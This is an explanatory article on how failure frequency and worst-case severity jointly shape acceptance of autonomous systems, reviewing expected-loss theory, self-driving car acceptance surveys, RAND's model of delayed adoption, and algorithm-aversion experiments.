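# How error rate and worst-case severity jointly shape acceptance of autonomous systems

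## What error rate, severity and acceptance mean

An autonomous system is a machine or program that carries out a task without a person deciding each step. Examples include self-driving cars and AI agents, which are AI models that use software tools to edit files, send messages or make payments. All autonomous systems fail sometimes. People deciding whether to ride in one, give it work or share a street with it can weigh how often it fails and how much harm its failures do.

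Error rate and severity are harder to combine than to describe separately. A system that fails often but mildly may do the same total damage as one that rarely fails but causes severe harm when it does. Engineers combine the two by multiplying the probability of a failure by the harm it would cause. Researchers have used surveys, laboratory choice tasks and driving simulators to study whether other people judge machines in a similar way, but these methods do not all measure the same thing.

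### Error rate

A system's error rate is its number of failures per unit of exposure. The unit can be a task, a mile, an hour of operation or a year that a person lives near the system, and the choice can completely change how high the rate seems.

Road deaths show how much. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US regulator for vehicle safety, counted 39,254 deaths on American roads in 2024. In NHTSA's *Quick Facts 2024* the same toll also appears as 107 deaths a day, as 11.54 deaths per 100,000 people and as 1.19 deaths per 100 million vehicle miles. A hundred and seven deaths a day sounds like a standing disaster. One death per 84 million miles, which is the same fact, sounds close to perfect. (The rate is still falling: NHTSA's estimate for the first half of 2026 is 1.02 per 100 million miles, according to Potter, in *US Road Deaths Drop To One Of Their Lowest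 Levels In History*.)

Trends also depend on the unit. Between 1975 and 2024, the American traffic death rate fell by 64% per mile but only 44% per person, according to the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety's *Fatality Facts 2024* (2026). The number of deaths fell by only about 12%, because the population grew and total mileage grew by a factor of two and a half. The per-mile figure helps a traveller judge how dangerous a trip is, but the per-person figure matters more to a health official. If robotaxis halved deaths per mile but led everyone to travel twice as far, deaths per person would not change.

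The error rate also depends on what counts as a failure. American police reported 6.18 million crashes in 2024, of which 36,297 were fatal, or about one in 170. Human drivers have a reported crash roughly every 530,000 miles and a fatal one roughly every 90 million. Anyone who claims that a machine drives better than people therefore has to count the same kind of event for both.

An AI agent's error rate is most naturally measured per task. Suppose an agent fails at one task in 10,000. An employee who gives it 20 tasks a day will see a failure once every 500 working days on average, while a company that gives it 100,000 tasks a day will see an average of ten failures daily. The error rate is the same, but the employee and the company will probably describe the agent's reliability very differently.

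Kaplan and Garrick's *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk* (1981) reserves "frequency" for the countable outcome of repeated trials and "probability" for a degree of belief, a distinction that matters for very rare failures. The road figures are frequencies, but a developer who announces that a new system will fail once in 10 million tasks, before anyone has run it that many times, is stating a probability.

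### Severity and expected loss

Severity is how much harm a failure does. In *The Words of Risk Analysis*, a set of lecture slides for engineers, Haugen and Rausand express it as either a sum of money or a category. Their five-step scale runs from minor damage, such as a slight injury or an annoyance, to catastrophe, which means several deaths or the total loss of the system with major damage around it. Categories are enough for ranking failures, but multiplying severity by probability requires a number, so someone has to value a broken leg, a leaked file and a dented bumper in the same unit. Kaplan and Garrick note that damage can instead stay multidimensional, with lives and property measured separately.

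Worst-case severity is the harm done by the worst failure that can credibly happen, however rare. Haugen and Rausand call the most harmful physically possible scenario the worst case, regardless of its likelihood, and use a separate term, the worst credible scenario, for the most harmful one that is still plausible. A car could in principle strike a fuel tanker outside a crowded school, but a regulator who planned around that event would never approve any car, with or without a human driver. The worst credible scenario is therefore the useful standard, though people can disagree about which scenarios are credible, and a new kind of system has little history to settle the disagreement.

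Expected loss brings frequency and severity together. Give each type of failure a number i, and let pᵢ be its probability per unit of exposure and sᵢ its severity. Then, for a system with n types of failure,

expected loss = p₁s₁ + p₂s₂ + … + pₙsₙ = Σ pᵢsᵢ

The result combines the units of both parts, such as dollars per task or deaths per year. TU Delft's *Definition of Risk*, an engineering textbook chapter, uses this sum as its primary definition of risk. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Risk* (2007), the 1975 Reactor Safety Study of American nuclear plants introduced it into risk analysis, and it then became the standard technical meaning of "risk" in many disciplines.

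### Two systems with the same expected loss

System A fails once in 100 tasks, and each failure costs $10. System B fails once in 10 million tasks, and each failure costs $1 million. Both have an expected loss of 10 cents per task (1/100 × $10 for A and 1/10,000,000 × $1,000,000 for B). But if failures are independent, an owner's experience over a million tasks would differ between the two systems.

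| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Failure rate | 1 in 100 tasks | 1 in 10 million tasks |
| Cost of one failure | $10 | $1 million |
| Expected loss per task | $0.10 | $0.10 |
| Expected loss over a million tasks | $100,000 | $100,000 |
| Likely experience over a million tasks | About 10,000 failures, with a total cost nearly always within $2,000 or so of the average | A 90% chance of no failure at all, and a chance of just under 10% of losing $1 million or more |

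The owner of B never pays $100,000. The bill is nothing, or it is a million dollars, or very occasionally several million.

Few people would treat A and B alike, and some risk analysts think they are right. Kaplan and Garrick find the formula "probability times consequence" misleading because it equates a rare, severe scenario with a frequent, mild one. They prefer to say that risk is probability *and* consequence, by which they mean a full list of scenarios, each with its own probability and damage. A risk curve drawn from this list shows the probability of suffering at least a given amount of damage. For a single task, A's curve stays at one in 100 up to $10, where it ends, while B's stays at one in 10 million up to $1 million. Expected loss reduces each curve to its mean, which is the same for both.

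Someone can also prefer A without making an arithmetic mistake. B has the same average loss as A but is riskier in the sense Rothschild and Stiglitz introduced in 1970, because some of the probability is moved out to the extremes. Choosing A is therefore consistent for anyone who considers losing $1 million more than 100,000 times as bad as losing $10. The matter is more contested when lives are at stake. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares a 1 in 1,000 chance that one person dies with a 1 in 100,000 chance that fifty people die. The second gamble has half the expected deaths, so anyone who values all deaths equally and wants to minimize the expected total must prefer it. Yet according to the encyclopedia, it seems morally reasonable to choose the first gamble to avoid the larger disaster, even though more deaths are expected.

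People might prefer A for several reasons. One is dread, which people feel toward risks they see as uncontrollable, catastrophic and fatal, and which makes them want those risks reduced more. Another is doubt about B's stated failure rate. A tester who watches A for 1,000 tasks will see about ten failures, but 1,000 tasks with B will almost certainly produce none, whether its true rate is one in 10 million or one in 100,000. A third is the risk of ruin, since a small firm can pay $10 many times but may not survive a single $1 million bill. It may also matter who bears the harm. Haugen and Rausand, following the sociologist Charles Perrow, distinguish among a system's operators, users with no influence over it, innocent bystanders and generations not yet born. All these motives favor A over B, so we can't tell from the choice alone which of them are at work.

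The question, then, is whether frequency and severity combine in people's judgements as expected loss implies, and if not, how. Expected loss makes a sharp prediction here. If the benefit of a system stays the same and people will put up with a fixed amount of expected harm per task, the failure rate they tolerate should fall in step with severity: ten times the harm, a tenth of the rate. A slightly more general form is

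tolerated rate = c / sᵏ

where s is severity, c is a constant, and k measures how heavily severity counts. Expected loss corresponds to k = 1. At k = 2, a tenfold rise in harm would cut the tolerated rate a hundredfold, and at k close to 0 people would barely be looking at severity at all.

Acceptance may not follow a smooth curve. People might refuse every system whose worst failure exceeds some limit, however improbable that failure is, or they might treat tiny probabilities as zero. Acceptance could depart from the product of probability and harm because of how people treat either one. Prospect theory, Kahneman and Tversky's 1979 account of how people choose between gambles, replaces probabilities with "decision weights" because people in experiments do not appear to take probabilities at face value.

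### What researchers measure when they measure acceptance

Acceptance means that people use a system, rely on it, or tolerate its use by others, or say they would. An experiment or survey usually measures one of four forms of acceptance.

The simplest measure of acceptance is a stated tolerance. A respondent reads a description of a system and names a failure rate low enough to accept, or picks one from a list. Because this is a stated preference, respondents face no consequences for answering carelessly. Wording can also affect the answers, especially the word "risk". Vlek's 1996 list of eleven formal definitions of risk in the social sciences, reprinted by TU Delft, includes both the seriousness of the worst possible consequence and the expected loss. Two respondents with identical beliefs could therefore give different answers to the same question about "risk" because they interpret the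 word differently.

Psychologists more often ask participants to choose between a machine and a human, for instance whether a program or a person should make a forecast, sometimes with the participants' own money at stake. Some of these studies examine algorithm aversion, a preference for a human over an algorithm even when people know or have seen that the algorithm performs better.

Human-factors researchers, who study how people work with machines, look at reliance during use, meaning whether people act on a system's output or leave it in charge. Li, Ye and colleagues (2025) explain in *Effect of Reliability, Its Framing and Error Bias on Trust* that aviation researchers usually divide this behaviour in two. Operators show compliance when they respond to an alarm, and reliance in a narrower sense when they carry on as normal while the alarm is silent.

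The remaining measure is public support, which includes the views of people who may never use the system. They express it by saying whether they would allow the system on the roads or in hospitals, or by voting on it. Nordhoff, Hagenzieker and colleagues stress in *Instrument for the assessment of road user automated vehicle acceptance* that pedestrians, cyclists and other drivers also have to accept an automated vehicle, and they criticize earlier work for looking mostly at the people inside it.

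A result on one of these measures may not hold for another. Questions about tolerance often don't mention an alternative, whereas people choosing between a machine and a human have to compare the two. Someone who says that a diagnostic program may err in at most one case in 1,000 might still pick one that errs in one in 20 if the available doctor errs in one in ten. Survey respondents are told the failure rate, but users mostly know only what has happened so far, and at 20 tasks a day System B would fail a given user about once in 1,400 years. Public support concerns risks to other people and benefits that may go to someone else, so a commuter who rides in robotaxis every morning might still vote to keep them away from the local school.

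Reported trust and behaviour can differ even within one session. Li and colleagues put 30 people in a driving simulator with an automated system whose advice was right in 100%, 75% or 50% of cases. Participants reported more trust when the possible error was a false alarm (an obstacle reported on an empty road) than when it was a miss, but they did better at the joint driving task when it was a miss. The researchers treated success at that task as an outward sign of trust. The experiment had only ten people at each level of reliability, nearly all of them students, so it supports few conclusions about drivers in general, but it suggests that questionnaire answers may be a poor guide to behaviour.

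### Acceptance and acceptability

None of these measures settles whether people *ought* to accept a risk, which is the question of acceptability. Taebi (2016), in *Bridging the Gap between Social Acceptance and Ethical Acceptability*, describes social acceptance as the fact that a community accepts or merely tolerates a new technology, and ethical acceptability as a reflection on the moral issues it raises. For example, Americans accept human driving almost without thinking, at 107 deaths a day, but it does not follow that the toll is acceptable.

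Taebi lists several ways in which people can accept what they should not. They may have been misinformed. In Louisiana, a company invited communities to nominate sites for a "chemical facility" without telling them it was a uranium enrichment plant or giving them a quantitative estimate of the danger. The company also consulted communities farther away but not the people who lived closest. In other cases, acceptance may be a problem because compensation works as a bribe, the procedure is unfair, or the harm falls on other countries or on people not yet born.

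People may also reject a machine that would hurt fewer of them than the human it replaces, and their refusal does not make the machine unsafe. But Taebi warns against treating opposition as a mere obstacle, because it sometimes points to an ethical problem that the planners missed.

Some driving research defines these two terms differently. Nordhoff and colleagues quote Schade and Schlag's definition, in which "acceptability" is people's judgement of a measure before its introduction and "acceptance" is their attitude and behaviour afterwards. Both are acceptance in Taebi's sense, since both describe what people think or do.

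Whether a risk is morally acceptable depends partly on whether people accept it. Taebi argues that an assessment of acceptability is incomplete without the opinions of the people exposed to the risk, because they have a moral right to know about it and to consent, and because they often have local knowledge that outside experts lack.

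## How often people say a machine may fail, at each level of harm

Researchers can find out which risks people accept by watching what they do or by asking them. Chauncey Starr, an American engineer, used behaviour in the revealed-preference method he published in 1969. The method assumes that society has already reached a roughly optimal balance between the risks and benefits of the technologies it uses. A new technology is then acceptable if it is no riskier than existing ones that bring similar benefits. Liu, Wang and Vincent write in *Self-Driving Vehicles against Human Drivers* that, by this reasoning, a self-driving car would be acceptable as soon as it was as safe as human drivers are now.

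Surveys of stated preferences don't require this assumption. They also let researchers vary the frequency and severity of failures independently, whereas on real roads they can observe only the combination that exists.

### From answers to accepted frequencies

Liu, Yang and Xu (2019), in *How Safe Is Safe Enough for Self‐Driving Vehicles?*, developed a method for converting people's answers into accepted frequencies and tried it on 499 people in China. Liu, Wang and Vincent then gave nearly the same survey to 549 people in South Korea and compared the two countries' results.

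Interviewers approached people in parks, shopping malls, bus stations and similar places. The researchers randomly assigned each person to answer questions about either human-driven or self-driving cars, so nobody compared the two directly. Both groups first read figures for road deaths and injuries worldwide, in their own country and in the United States. The self-driving group also read a description of self-driving cars that would handle all daily transport in the future.

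Respondents then saw a list of scenarios, each giving a harm and a frequency, such as one road death a year for every 10,000 people. The harm was property damage, injury or death, and each harm appeared at eight frequencies. The frequencies ran from 1 in 100 down to 1 in a million for property damage and injury, and from 1 in 1,000 down to 1 in 10 million for death. Respondents marked each scenario "never accept", "hard to accept", "easy to accept" or "fully accept", and the researchers counted the last two answers as acceptance.

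They then fitted a logarithmic curve to the share of people who accepted each frequency. For deaths caused by self-driving cars in South Korea, the curve is

share accepting = −0.096 ln(f) − 0.752

where f is the number of deaths per person per year and ln is the natural logarithm. At one death per 100,000 people, ln(f) is −11.5 and the share comes to 35%. At one per million it is 57%. Each tenfold rise in frequency lowers the share by 0.096 × ln(10), or about 22 percentage points, whether the starting point is one in a million or one in 100,000.

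The last step is to set the share to 0.5 and solve the equation for f. This gives 2.2 deaths per million people per year, the frequency that half of the Korean respondents would accept from self-driving cars.

All twelve curves (three harms, two kinds of car, two countries) fitted closely, explaining more than 90% of the variation in shares. But they can't all hold at every rate, because the Korean equation gives an acceptance of minus 9% at one death per 1,000 people, the highest death rate on the list. A smooth curve is also weak evidence of how any one person thinks. If each respondent refused everything above a private limit, and those limits differed from person to person, the share accepting would still fall gradually.

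### How much rarer a death has to be

The table gives the frequencies that half of each group would accept, in cases per million people per year. The bottom row, which Liu and colleagues did not publish, shows their figures for property damage divided by their figures for death.

| Harm | South Korea, human-driven | South Korea, self-driving | China, human-driven | China, self-driving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
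| Property damage | 310 | 87 | 190 | 51 |
| Injury | 86 | 24 | 47 | 19 |
| Death | 10 | 2.2 | 2.1 | 0.5 |
| Property damage ÷ death | 31 | 40 | 90 | 102 |

Respondents wanted worse failures to be rarer. The failure rate that half of them would accept was about 30 to 100 times lower for deaths than for property damage.

If people judged by expected loss, the ratio would equal the number of damaged cars they consider as bad as one death. Assuming $10,000 of damage per car, a ratio between 30 and 100 would value a death at $300,000 to $1 million. The US Department of Transportation values a prevented death at more than $13 million in its cost-benefit analyses, about 1,300 times the assumed damage. With those values, the exponent k in the formula c / sᵏ, which measures how heavily severity counts, is roughly 0.5 to 0.65. Expected loss requires a k of 1, so these respondents gave severity less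 weight than an expected-loss calculation would.

This result goes against the common idea that people demand disproportionate protection from the worst outcomes, but it depends heavily on the dollar value assigned to each harm. Korean and Chinese respondents had no reason to use American figures. If a death is valued at $1 million, the Chinese answers match expected loss almost exactly.

The list of frequencies is a more serious problem. Few people have a feel for the difference between one in 100,000 and one in a million, and Liu and colleagues acknowledge that poor numeracy may have affected the answers. Respondents who cannot make sense of such numbers may judge each one by its place in the list, taking the low end as safe and the high end as dangerous. The frequencies listed for deaths were ten times lower than those for injury and property damage, so someone who judged purely by position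 would seem to want deaths to be ten times rarer than injuries, even if they had not considered severity at all.

The table gives some reason to suspect that this happened. Property damage and injury shared the same list, and their accepted frequencies differ only by a factor of 2.7 to 4. Between injury and death, where the list shifted, the factor is between 9 and 38. In South Korea it is 9 for human-driven cars and 11 for self-driving ones, which is close to the tenfold shift in the list. The Chinese factors of 22 and 38 are too large for the list alone to explain. If the shift did contribute a full factor of ten, the true accepted frequency of property damage would be only about 3 to 10 times that of death. A survey that used one list for all three harms could settle whether the shift affected the answers.

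### Four to five times as safe

At any given frequency, fewer people accepted the risk from self-driving cars than from human-driven ones. The gap averaged 11 or 12 percentage points. Acceptance of both kinds of car fell as the harm became more severe, but the gap was nearly the same for property damage, injury and death.

At ten deaths per million people a year, half of the Korean respondents accepted the risk from human drivers and 35% accepted it from self-driving cars. Acceptance rises by only 22 points with each tenfold cut in deaths, so deaths from self-driving cars would have to fall by a factor of 4.6 to close the 15-point gap.

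Liu and colleagues repeated this comparison at each acceptance level from 30% to 80%, in ten-point steps, and averaged the results. The average ratio for deaths was 5.5 in South Korea and 4.7 in China. They summarize this as people demanding that self-driving cars be four to five times as safe as human-driven ones. The average ratio for injuries was 4.0 in South Korea and 2.4 in China, and for property damage it was 3.5 in both countries.

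People vary widely around these averages. Self-driving cars would need to cut deaths to a third of the number human drivers cause to satisfy 30% of Koreans, and to about a ninth to satisfy 80%. The estimates for high levels of acceptance are also the least reliable. The Chinese value for 80% acceptance of self-driving cars is 0.0075 deaths per million, about a thirteenth of the lowest frequency respondents saw, so it comes entirely from extending the curve.

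The absolute frequencies are harder to believe than the ratios. South Korea's road death rate at the time was 85 per million people a year, about eight times what half of the respondents said they would accept from human drivers. China's was 188 per million, about 90 times the level accepted there. On the fitted curve, only about a quarter of the Koreans asked about human-driven cars would accept their country's existing rate, yet 71% of those asked held a driving licence.

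Baruch Fischhoff and colleagues had found a milder version of this pattern in 1978, when laypeople wanted motor vehicles to be several times safer than they were. Liu and colleagues attribute it to people having to tolerate more risk than they find acceptable to get the benefits of cars. Under Starr's method, the same behaviour would count as approval. Neither reading is reliable, because commuters without a bus service have little choice about driving, and survey respondents can reject every car as too dangerous without having to stop driving.

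If respondents in both groups answered too strictly, dividing one group's figure by the other's would cancel out some of the excess. That makes the four-to-five-times ratio more trustworthy than another standard the researchers proposed, that self-driving cars would become "broadly acceptable" only when they were dozens to hundreds of times safer than current traffic. That standard comes from comparing the stated frequencies with the real toll, so the excess would not cancel out.

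In *Self-Driving Cars Can’t Eliminate All Accidents So How Safe is Safe Enough?*, an interview about the 2019 survey, the researchers called their results "not conclusive" because they came from one survey. *Derivation of harmonised high-level safety requirements for self-driving cars using railway experience*, an engineering paper that works out permissible failure rates for the cars' subsystems, nevertheless cites the survey's figure as evidence of how safe society expects the cars to be.

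### Trust, fear and a safer taxi

Liu and colleagues also considered two possible reasons people hold the machine to a stricter standard: low trust and "negative affect", which here means fear and dread at the thought of the ride.

In one study, 292 Chinese students imagined taking a taxi. Half read about a human driver and half about a self-driving car, both described as being as safe as human drivers are on average. On scales from 1 to 10, those who read about the self-driving car found the risk of the trip less acceptable (4.7 against 5.4), trusted the driving less (5.4 against 6.4), and felt much more fear and dread (6.3 against 4.0).

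The researchers then ran a mediation analysis, which estimates how much of a difference between groups a third variable explains. Lower trust accounted for a drop of about half a point in how acceptable the risk seemed. Fear and dread had no statistically significant effect. A repeat with 273 South Korean students gave the same pattern.

The Korean students also said how willing they would be to ride. Fear accounted for a 1.2-point drop in willingness, and lower trust for a 0.4-point drop. People may apparently judge a risk tolerable and still not want to ride in the car.

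These results don't establish that distrust causes people to reject the risk, since each student rated everything in one sitting. The students read that the car was as safe as the average driver, then gave its driving a lower trust score. Some of them may not have believed the description. In that case, the demand for a car four to five times as safe partly reflects doubt about the safety claim, and good evidence could reduce it. Such evidence wouldn't sway people who believe the claim and still want more safety from a machine.

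To check their ratio directly, the researchers asked another 120 Koreans the same taxi question, but made the self-driving taxi five times as safe as the average driver. Respondents now accepted its risk about as much as the human driver's (4.61 against 4.62), and their trust and willingness to ride did not differ significantly between the two. They still feared the self-driving taxi more (5.4 against 3.5).

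This is weaker support for the original finding than it looks. The researchers tested only a fivefold improvement in safety, so a taxi twice as safe might have done as well. They also reused the human-driver answers from the earlier Korean study. The fivefold improvement raised acceptance of the self-driving taxi only from about 4.0 to 4.6 on a ten-point scale, which also suggests that people respond weakly to the numbers.

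### Drivers who think they are better than average

American surveys suggest that people also demand very safe self-driving cars because they overrate their own driving. In three studies with 4,566 participants, *How safe is safe enough?* (Shariff, Bonnefon and Rahwan, 2021) asked how safe a self-driving car would have to be before people would ride in it, and how safely they themselves drove. The researchers suspected the better-than-average effect, the tendency of most people to rate themselves above average at common tasks. If a driver wrongly believes that she is far safer than others, a car that is 10% safer than the average driver seems less safe to her than her own driving.

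For the first study, the polling company YouGov surveyed a nationally representative sample, and 1,745 people answered the key questions. Half set a minimum safety standard for a self-driving car from Uber or Lyft, and half set one for a human driver working for the same companies. They used a slider that ran from 0% (as many accidents as the average driver) to 100% (no accidents). Only 11% would ride in a self-driving car that was 10% safer than the average driver.

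The same people estimated what share of accidents would disappear if everyone drove as they did, and their median answer was 66%. People who rated their own driving more highly demanded more safety from a self-driving car, and this self-rating predicted the level they demanded better than age or gender did.

Shariff and colleagues acknowledge two defects in the slider. Respondents could not say that they drove worse than average, and many may have read its awkward unit, "percentage of accidents eliminated", as a ranking. In a second YouGov survey, with 896 usable responses, the researchers therefore used percentiles ("a safer driver than X% of drivers in the US"). The median respondent claimed to be safer than 76% of American drivers. Only half of drivers can be above the median, so many respondents overrated themselves. Again, those who rated themselves highly demanded safer self-driving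 cars, and respondents held self-driving cars to a higher standard than human drivers at nearly every level of safety.

The third study tested whether people demand so much of self-driving cars because they overrate their own driving. Half of its 1,925 participants, recruited from Amazon's online job marketplace Mechanical Turk, first read an explanation of the better-than-average effect that used driving as an example. The explanation lowered their rating of their own driving from the 73rd percentile to the 61st. They also became less demanding of human drivers, but the standard they set for self-driving cars did not change significantly.

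That result counts against the simplest version of the explanation. People who rate their own driving more highly tend to want a safer machine, but lowering their opinion of their driving did not lower the safety they wanted. The two may share a cause, such as a general concern about safety, or people may have a separate reason to be strict with machines that remains after they become more modest. On average, participants in the third study wanted a self-driving car to be safer than 79% of drivers and a human driver to be safer than 68% of them.

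Anyone who takes taxis regularly has ridden with drivers who fall short of the 68%, so people's behaviour contradicts this stated standard too.

The American answers don't show how severity matters, because the questions were about "accidents" or safety in general. They are roughly consistent with the Asian surveys on the demand for extra safety. A car four to five times as safe as a human driver has 75% to 80% fewer deaths, a much larger improvement than the 10% that most Americans turned down.

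People who don't drive have no such self-image to protect. Hulse and colleagues found in 2018 that pedestrians and cyclists viewed automated vehicles more favourably than drivers did, according to *Community Driving-Safety Deterioration as a Push Factor for Public Endorsement* (2026). The article criticizes acceptance research for measuring how dangerous people find automated vehicles but rarely how dangerous they find the human drivers around them.

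### What more recent surveys found

European surveys from 2024 onwards have varied safety in other ways. Egner, in *Changes in Traffic Jams and Injuries Impact on Acceptability of Automated Vehicles* (2024), comes closest to separating frequency from severity. Respondents read scenarios in which self-driving trucks replaced human truck drivers, with the resulting changes in traffic jams, minor injuries, and major or fatal injuries. Each change was drawn at random, from a 100% fall to a 100% rise. After exclusions, 330 people had rated 1,583 scenarios.

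A given percentage change in major and fatal injuries affected acceptance about three times as much as the same percentage change in minor injuries. Minor injuries are much more common, so a 10% rise in them hurts many more people than a 10% rise in major and fatal ones. Each major or fatal injury must therefore have counted for considerably more than three minor ones.

Egner also found that a logarithmic scale fitted the answers better than a straight line, explaining 46% of the variation within respondents compared with 38%. On that scale, going from no change in injuries to 5% more lowers acceptance as much as going from 5% more to 35% more. Acceptance dropped sharply as the trucks went from slightly better than human drivers to slightly worse.

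The sample came from advertisements on Facebook and LinkedIn, and Egner calls the question's phrasing problematic. Egner also removed 47 responses that rejected the trucks even though everything improved. Some of those may have been careless, but others probably came from people who would not accept a self-driving truck at any level of safety, and their views are relevant to a study of acceptance.

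British respondents reacted just as strongly to the comparison with human drivers. Suraci, in *Safety drives public support of automated vehicles*, reports a December 2024 survey of 1,000 people by the British consultancy DG Cities. It asked about willingness to use an automated vehicle, compared with a "careful and competent" human driver:

| Safety of the automated vehicle | Share willing to use it |
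|---|---|
| Slightly less safe | 3.7% |
| As safe | 36.8% |
| Slightly safer | 56.5% |
| Much safer | About 75% |

In a second survey of the British public, in February 2025, support for the widespread introduction of automated vehicles nearly doubled if they would reduce deaths and serious injuries by 10% rather than leave them unchanged. Even a 5% reduction raised support from under half to nearly three-quarters, according to TransportXtra's *Public has safety concerns over advanced driver assistance systems*.

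This is hard to reconcile with a demand for cars four to five times as safe. On the Korean curve, a 10% cut in deaths would raise acceptance by one percentage point. The wording of the questions probably explains much of the difference. Korean respondents judged frequencies alone, and most could not have said offhand whether ten deaths per million was better or worse than the current rate. British respondents were told that the vehicle was safer than a human driver, or that casualties would fall. People seem to respond strongly to being told that safety will improve, but only weakly to the size of the improvement.

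People may also misjudge how safe human drivers are now. Britain had 29,711 deaths and serious injuries on its roads in 2023, but the average guess in the December survey was 11,402, and 92% of respondents guessed too low. Someone who wants a machine to be as safe as human drivers may therefore be imagining fewer deaths and injuries than human drivers cause.

Discussion doesn't necessarily correct such impressions. The Department for Transport's *Statement of safety principles public perceptions research* (2026) describes workshops with 84 people in Leicester, Stirling and rural Norfolk. Participants discussed the legal standard in Great Britain, which requires automated vehicles to be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers. When facilitators presented the national casualty figures, those who already thought well of British drivers found the figures proportionate to the amount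 of driving, and those who didn't found them high.

Most participants rejected the average driver as a benchmark, and they accepted "careful and competent" only once they understood that it meant better than average. The share who called it a reasonable benchmark rose from 38% before the workshops to 73% afterwards. DG Cities helped run this study too, so it does not independently confirm the earlier surveys.

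Meeting a stated threshold may not be enough for people to accept a machine. The robotaxi company Waymo claims 91% fewer serious-injury crashes than human drivers, which would make its cars about eleven times as safe on that measure. Yet PPI's *Building Trust Through Transparency* (2026) cites a recent survey in which only 13% of American drivers said they would trust a self-driving vehicle enough to ride in it. Some of the other 87% may not know Waymo's figures, or may not believe them because Waymo reports them itself.

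### The cost of waiting

Holding self-driving cars to the standard people ask for could lead to more road deaths by delaying their introduction. To estimate how many, Nidhi Kalra and David Groves of the RAND Corporation modelled US road deaths and compared a policy of admitting automated vehicles when they were 10% safer than the average driver with policies of waiting until they were 75% or 90% safer. A car that is 75% safer is four times as safe, so the 75% policy is close to what the Chinese and Korean respondents wanted.

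RAND's *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* (2017) describes two of its 500 scenarios. In one, cars that are 10% safer than human drivers go on sale in 2020, improve with experience on the road and save 1.1 million lives by 2070. In the other, regulators hold the cars back until 2040, when they are nearly perfect. Buyers then adopt them faster, but the cars save only 580,000 lives by 2070. Early introduction saved more lives in the long run in all 500 scenarios.

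The result depends on the assumptions that cars learn by driving and that people will eventually buy them. RAND explains in its documentation that the model calculates the consequences of whatever its user assumes about how fast each will happen, and does not forecast the pace of either. RAND also disclosed that Kalra's husband had co-founded a self-driving vehicle company, and stated that neither he nor the company had influenced the work.

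Schneier's *AI vs. Human Drivers* quotes a neurosurgeon who compares the spread of driverless cars to a drug trial that doctors stop early because the treatment works so well that continuing to give patients a placebo would be wrong.

Liu and colleagues reply that crashes after an early introduction could put people off self-driving cars altogether. A car that is 10% safer than a human driver still causes about nine-tenths as many crashes, and people judge a crash more harshly when a machine was driving. But Liu and colleagues concede that their respondents' standard would also hold the cars back, by keeping them off the roads where they could gain the experience needed to meet it. They suggest a middle ground and say that their scheme is not ready for regulators to apply.

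The RAND researchers largely agree. Kalra expected the right answer to lie between "just better than average" and nearly perfect, because a backlash against even a fairly safe car could halt the industry. In *Self-Driving Cars Could Save Lives Even Before They're Perfected, Report Says*, Groves told Transport Topics that early deaths might put the technology "on ice for 20 years". The two RAND scenarios are also 20 years apart, so a backlash on this scale could eliminate most of the advantage of starting early.

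Neither RAND's model nor the surveys show how likely that is. RAND's figures show the harm a delay would cause if people kept buying the cars, and the surveys record what people say before they have lived with the cars.

The total number of lives saved also doesn't show who is saved. Koopman and Widen (2024), in *Breaking the Tyranny of Net Risk Metrics for Automated Vehicle Safety*, argue that "safer than a human driver" is too crude a test, partly because a technology can reduce total risk while transferring some of it to other people. Cars that protected their passengers very well but hit more pedestrians could still pass this test. Casualty counts also omit some failures that worry the public. *How Safe Is Really “Safe Enough” for Autonomous Vehicles?* gives examples of robotaxis blocking fire trucks or driving past stopped school buses, and warns that such stories easily overshadow a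 good statistical record.

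## How people react to errors they see

The surveys gave people failure rates as numbers. People who watch a system fail learn things that a rate leaves out, such as how far off the system was and whether they would have made the same mistake.

Forecasting experiments suggest that people often become less willing to use a machine after watching it perform, even when it did better than the human they could choose instead.

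### Betting on a forecaster after watching it

*Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015) reports five studies in which people bet on either a statistical model or a human forecaster. In Study 1, 361 people in a university laboratory acted as business school admissions officers. They read real applicants' test scores, interview ratings and work experience, and forecast how each applicant had performed as a percentile among classmates. A statistical model made the same forecasts from the same information.

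The researchers randomly assigned participants to four groups. One group made 15 practice forecasts and learned the right answer after each. Another watched the model make 15 forecasts and also learned the right answers. A third group saw both their own results and the model's, and a control group saw neither. Everyone then chose whether to be paid for their own forecasts or the model's on ten more applicants, at $1 for each forecast within 5 percentiles of the truth.

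Studies 3a and 3b moved the experiment online, with 410 and 1,036 participants. The task was to rank American states by their number of departing airline passengers, and the bet covered a single forecast worth up to $1. Two reanalyses of the original data, *An example data analysis* for Study 1 and *Reproducing the original findings* for Study 3b, give the number of people in each group who bet on the model. As percentages, they are:

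| What participants had seen | Bet on the model, Study 1 | Bet on the model, Study 3b |
|---|---|---|
| Neither forecaster | 65% | 54% |
| Their own forecasts | 63% | 60% |
| The model's forecasts | 26% | 44% |
| Both | 23% | 42% |

Seeing the model's performance lowered the share of people who bet on it by about 40 percentage points in Study 1 and 15 in Study 3b. Seeing their own mistakes did not make people significantly less likely to bet on themselves.

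The model was more accurate than the human forecasters in every study. Human forecasts had 15–29% more error than the model's on the business school task and 90–97% more on the airline task. Of the people who saw both forecasters, 83% saw the model do better. Even those 83% bet on the model less often than people who had not seen it forecast, although the difference was not statistically significant in Study 3a, the smaller airline study.

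In Study 4, 354 people chose between the model and a stranger who had taken part in Study 1. Seeing the model's forecasts still made them less likely to choose it, so pride in one's own forecasts doesn't fully explain the result. Pride may play some part, however, because they were more willing to choose the model over a stranger than Study 1's participants were to choose it over themselves.

In Study 1, seeing the model's forecasts lowered people's confidence in it but brought their estimates of its accuracy closer to the truth, so losing confidence was not in itself a mistake. The model came within 5 percentiles of the correct answer less than one time in five. People who had not seen its forecasts guessed that it did so almost half the time, while those who had seen them guessed 28%, or 37% if they had also seen their own results.

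Participants misjudged how their own forecasts compared with the model's. Their forecasts came within 5 percentiles of the correct answer only about 14% of the time, but those who had seen both their own forecasts and the model's put their success rate at 32% and the model's at 37%. On average, this group thought the model was slightly better, yet 77% of them bet on themselves.

Confidence ratings showed a similar imbalance. Seeing the model perform lowered confidence in it by about 0.7 standard deviations in Study 1 and 0.45 in Study 3b. Seeing the human perform lowered confidence in the human significantly only in Study 4. Most people who were equally confident in both forecasters bet on the human.

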